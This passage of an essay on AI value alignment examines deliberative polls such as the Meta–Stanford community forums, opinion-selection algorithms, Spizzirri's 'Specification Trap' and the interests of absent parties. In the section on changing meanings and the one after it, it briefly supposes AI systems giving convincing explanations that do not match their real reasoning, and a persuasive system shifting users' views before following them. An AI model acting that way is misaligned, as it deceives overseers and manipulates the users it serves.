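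Later work has developed both halves of the argument. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) repeats that preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and adds that researchers had mostly studied how to align a system with one person. Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance, and the Habermas Machine helped small groups write statements together. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, treats human preferences as evidence about how AI systems should behave but not the final standard, because a population's strong support for a discriminatory policy does not make it just.

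### The forums run by Meta and Stanford

Meta has run deliberative polls about AI with Stanford. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave, while a control group of 1,108 answered the questionnaires without joining the discussions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which followed Fishkin's model. Participants discussed 38 proposals in video meetings moderated by software.

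One set of proposals concerned whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to serve her better. The table gives the share in favour of two versions.

| Country | Use them even if the user is not informed, before and after | Use them if the user is informed and can view and delete them, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% → 30% | 77% → 83% |
| Germany | 34% → 25% | 78% → 81% |
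| Spain | 45% → 38% | 75% → 88% |
| United States | 44% → 34% | 67% → 78% |

In every country except Germany, average ratings of both versions changed significantly more among participants than among controls. But across all the questions, only 30 of the 144 comparisons between participants and controls (36 questions in each of four countries) were significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues say that an unchanged opinion is also a considered judgment, because participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it. That is true of participants who listened, but someone who ignored the discussion would also give the same answers twice.

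Chang and colleagues also say that the results generalize to the population of each country, which is more than the recruitment can support. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels. Of the 5,476 who were interested, 3,974 were invited and the rest became controls. Only 39 per cent of those invited took part, whereas 74 per cent of the controls completed the second survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater willingness to spend a weekend on a technology company's project.

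Meta also chose the four countries and helped set the subject. The proposals concerned how chatbots should behave and what users may do with them, but not whether a company should release a chatbot. A participant who thought Meta should have no access to anyone's conversations could oppose each proposal about those conversations, but could not put her own to a vote.

Another forum, in October 2024, covered how AI agents should interact with users and personalize their help, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks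 but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to risky tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before finalizing anything. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it instead of guessing.

It is much harder to tell what the companies did with these views. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) published the 2023 results on Meta's behalf for other companies, researchers and governments to use, and promised another forum. Meta says it shares the findings with its teams to inform product and policy decisions, but its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) names no product or rule that changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the participants' views underscored the importance of what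 the company was already focusing on. This agreement does not show whether Cohere would have followed a result it disliked. A company could show this by announcing beforehand what it would do if participants rejected its plans.

Other projects ask people to write the principles themselves. Tech Policy Press reports that the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, a written list of principles for an AI system. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the one participatory constitution they could find involved only US citizens.

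### Collective dialogues and the choice of representative opinions

When a thousand people write down their principles, nobody can read and vote on all of them. Andrew Konya and colleagues worked on this problem for Remesh, an online platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes how it works. Each participant writes an opinion and votes on a few written by others. A model predicts how that participant would have voted on the rest, and an algorithm then selects a short list of opinions to represent the group.

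Much of the resulting agreement is therefore a prediction of what people would say today, like an agent's guess about Ines. An organizer who wants considered judgments has to add a briefing and a discussion.

The organizer also has to decide what makes an opinion representative. In their 2025 work, Konya and colleagues measured consensus by the group that agrees least:

consensus = the highest value, among the selected opinions, of (the lowest approval in any political group)

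Suppose a developer asks how a chatbot should handle elections, and half the participants are on the left and half on the right. Seventy per cent of the left and 65 per cent of the right approve of "Explain each party's case", while 95 per cent of the left and 40 per cent of the right approve of "Refuse to discuss elections". Average approval is 67.5 per cent for both, but this measure takes the lower of the two groups' figures, so the first scores 65 and the second 40. The measure suits a developer who wants a rule that neither side hates, but it can also give a low rank to an opinion that matters a lot to one group and little to the others.

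A rule called justified representation protects such groups if they are large enough. When the algorithm selects k opinions to represent n people, every group of at least n/k people who share an opinion must include someone who approves of at least one selected opinion. With 100 people and five selected opinions, the rule protects only groups of 20 or more. Hafid and colleagues tested several ways of selecting opinions on real data from Remesh and found that none was best by every democratic standard. A developer who chooses among them therefore makes a value judgment before training begins.

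### From a discussion to a rule for a system

Suppose that a developer wants to use the American result in the table to justify a rule for its assistant. The argument would run as follows:

1. After discussion, 78 per cent of the American participants favoured letting a chatbot use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them.
2. The wider American public would reach a similar view under the same conditions.
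3. The situations the assistant will meet are relevantly like the one the participants had in mind.
4. A rule that the public would favour under those conditions ought to govern the assistant.
5. The public's view will still deserve this weight for as long as the rule is in force.
6. So the assistant ought to follow the rule.

Only line 1 reports what happened at the forum. If the developer gives each of the next four lines an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. The other 34 per cent is the chance that this argument for the rule fails, which could happen even if the rule is good.

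To generalise from the participants to the public, the developer has to assume that people who stayed at home would have responded as the participants did. YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans, of whom 393, or about one in ten, took part. If support among the rest would have reached only 60 per cent after the same weekend, support among everyone interviewed would be about 62 per cent. The majority would therefore remain even if the assumption were wrong by a fairly large amount, which would not be true if support among participants had been 52 per cent.

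The weakest step is probably the one from the question participants answered to the situation the system faces. The participants discussed chatbots in 2023, and by the following year the organizers had moved on to agents. An agent with access to a user's email can see much that she never typed into a conversation. It is also harder to apply the condition that the user is informed when she agreed to a notice two years ago and has since developed dementia. People who want an agent to ask for approval may be picturing one large payment. If the agent makes 300 small purchases a month, its user may soon approve them all without looking.

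General principles win wider agreement than detailed rules, but they leave more undecided. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but wide disagreement about what these principles required. A developer who tells an assistant to be fair because everybody favours fairness still has to decide what it should do when a landlord asks for help choosing between tenants.

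Line 4 is the bridge premise, and its plausibility depends on the kind of weight the developer claims for the participants' views. Support for the rule grew in all four countries after participants heard the objections, which is some evidence that the rule treats users decently. The participants' views carry much less procedural weight, because Omar, who uses the assistant but did not attend, never gave them power to decide for him, and the company remained free to ignore them. He might have a better reason to accept the rule if the company had promised to follow the outcome and he had had an equal chance of being invited.

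People in different countries can also disagree. After discussion, 65 per cent of Brazilians but 32 per cent of Germans favoured letting chatbots personalize their answers using data such as a user's online activity. When the proposal required the user's permission, support was 83 per cent in Brazil and 58 per cent in Germany, and majorities in Spain and the United States also supported it. The permission requirement comes close to what Gabriel hoped to find, a rule that people can accept for different reasons. It works because each user can decide for herself, but a rule about whether an assistant may help someone write propaganda cannot satisfy every user in this way.

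Finally, the developer has to assume that the judgment will count as much later as it does now. Participants in Dallas had moved most of the way back towards their old policy views within ten months. People may also change their minds for good reasons once they have lived with a technology. The developer can make line 5 safer by giving the rule an expiry date and holding another discussion before it expires.

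### Appeals to what people would endorse

A designer could try to avoid these steps by telling a system to follow what people would want on reflection. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. As Gabriel describes it, the system would follow a combined version of what people would want if they were better informed, quicker at thinking, closer to their own ideals and more mature as a community. This is a theory of informed preference for all of humanity, so it raises the same question of which informed self to consult. It also requires predicting what people would want under those conditions, and nobody can check that prediction.

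The principles that developers have given to models can be much closer to raw preferences. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote a principle for choosing the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". Following it means predicting how an audience would react, which may differ from what the audience would endorse after reflection. Readers may be annoyed by a blunt answer about a funeral custom and later be glad of it, or enjoy a flattering answer and later resent it.

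### The Specification Trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of human values is enough to keep an increasingly powerful AI system aligned, whether a developer derives it from raw preferences, considered judgments or anything else. He gives three reasons. First, data about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no formula can rank them correctly. Third, AI systems alter the world in ways that change the meaning of the words in any statement of values.

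Spizzirri applies the first reason to assistance games, in which a system tries to learn a person's goals by interacting with her. The designer assumes that the person's values form a utility function, which places every outcome on a single scale. Spizzirri calls this assumption a value commitment disguised as a modelling choice, and says that it "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it".

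Spizzirri makes a similar point about constructivism, the view that moral truths are the product of a rational procedure, though he does not discuss deliberative polls there. A developer who held this view might build the procedure into an AI system instead of its results. Spizzirri answers that constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Habermas disagree about what the right procedure delivers, and that no data about behaviour can show which of them is correct. The same objection applies to a developer who replaces quick ratings with deliberative polls, because she still makes a value judgment, now in choosing the briefing, sample and voting rule instead of the raters.

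That is correct, but it does not count against deliberation in particular, because every method needs a bridge premise, including Spizzirri's own. He wants systems whose values keep developing through contact with people and with the human practice of moral argument, and he concedes that this would not solve the is-ought gap either, since "nothing can". If most moral argument in a society were in defence of slavery, a sceptic could ask why a system should stay in contact with it, and Spizzirri would have to appeal to a value to answer.

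If every method needs a bridge premise, the best a developer can do is choose one she can justify. The premise that views resting on false beliefs deserve less weight is easy to defend, and it favours a well-briefed participant over a rater who skimmed two answers. The premise that whatever people click on is good is very hard to defend. This reply helps only developers who state their premise and argue for it. Spizzirri's criticism still applies to someone who reports that 78 per cent favoured a rule and treats the matter as settled.

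Spizzirri's point about changing meanings is harder to answer. Suppose people agree that AI systems should be transparent, meaning that a system should explain its reasoning clearly. Later systems learn to give clear, convincing explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. The people who endorsed transparency never had to say whether they wanted clear explanations or accurate ones, because they could not yet see the difference. They could decide in a new forum, though he would say that their new answer becomes another fixed target as soon as training ends.

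Laws are also fixed between amendments, and people can live with them if they can amend them in time. Letting a system's values change during ordinary use is also risky, because the system would be talking to the people whose judgments were supposed to guide it. A system as persuasive as those Hackenburg and colleagues tested could shift its users' views and then follow them. Spizzirri accepts that such development could go wrong or be manipulated, but thinks observers could study it and step in, as adults do with children. This would be easier with a fixed rule to compare the system with, which is a reason to keep rules and revise them often.

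### People and animals outside the room

*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, justifies such forums on the grounds that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. By that standard, the forums leave out many people. Every participant in 2023 was an adult on an online survey panel in one of four countries, but children also use chatbots, and companies' choices affect people in many other countries who cannot question those companies.

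Even a proposal that seems to concern only the user can affect someone else. Suppose Hana tells a chatbot about her brother's debts. The rule that participants favoured most requires that she know the chatbot will use the conversation and allows her to delete it, but it gives her brother neither protection. Participants might have thought of people like him, but the proposal mentioned only the user.

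Participants gave weight to an absent person when a question mentioned one. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for letting people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without the other person knowing was between 2.9 and 4.0 in the four countries. If the other person knew, it was between 5.9 and 6.6. Some participants may simply dislike deception, but they could also easily imagine being the other person. Opinion leaned the same way before the weekend discussion, so participants did not need it to notice the problem.

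Animals and people not yet born are harder to include. Gabriel asks whether AI systems should serve only people now alive, and whether animals' interests count. Following people's preferences will protect future generations only as far as people today care about them, and he expects people to care less about more distant generations. He therefore thinks future people should count in their own right. This is another value premise, and polling people now alive can't establish it.

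Participants' views also carry a different kind of weight when an affected party is absent. Suppose farmers and shoppers discuss how an AI system should manage a barn of 20,000 hens, and agree on a plan that saves money by keeping the hens more crowded. Their informed preferences may help make the plan good for the farmers and shoppers, but cannot make it good for the hens. A fair vote gives the farmers and shoppers a reason to accept the result, but the hens did not agree to the vote or the plan. The participants' judgment can only be evidence of what is good for the hens, and it is weak evidence if nobody told the participants how crowding affects hens.

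Organizers can reduce the problem by having someone speak for those who are absent, such as animals and future generations, or by ruling out some results in advance, as human rights do. They could also ask participants to choose as if they did not know which generation they belonged to. Neuman suggests that language models might approach a "view from everywhere" because they contain traces of so many human standpoints. He warns that their training data has gaps, and that a model can describe suffering without understanding it as a lived condition. The gaps are widest for animals and future generations, because the data includes a great deal written about animals but nothing written by either group.

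Unlike Hana's brother, hens and future people cannot complain if someone misrepresents their interests, so an organizer has to look for mistakes in other ways, such as having a vet check claims about the hens' health. A developer also has reason to defer less to a forum about a barn than to one about what a chatbot may remember, because the participants in the barn forum save money from choices that harm the hens.
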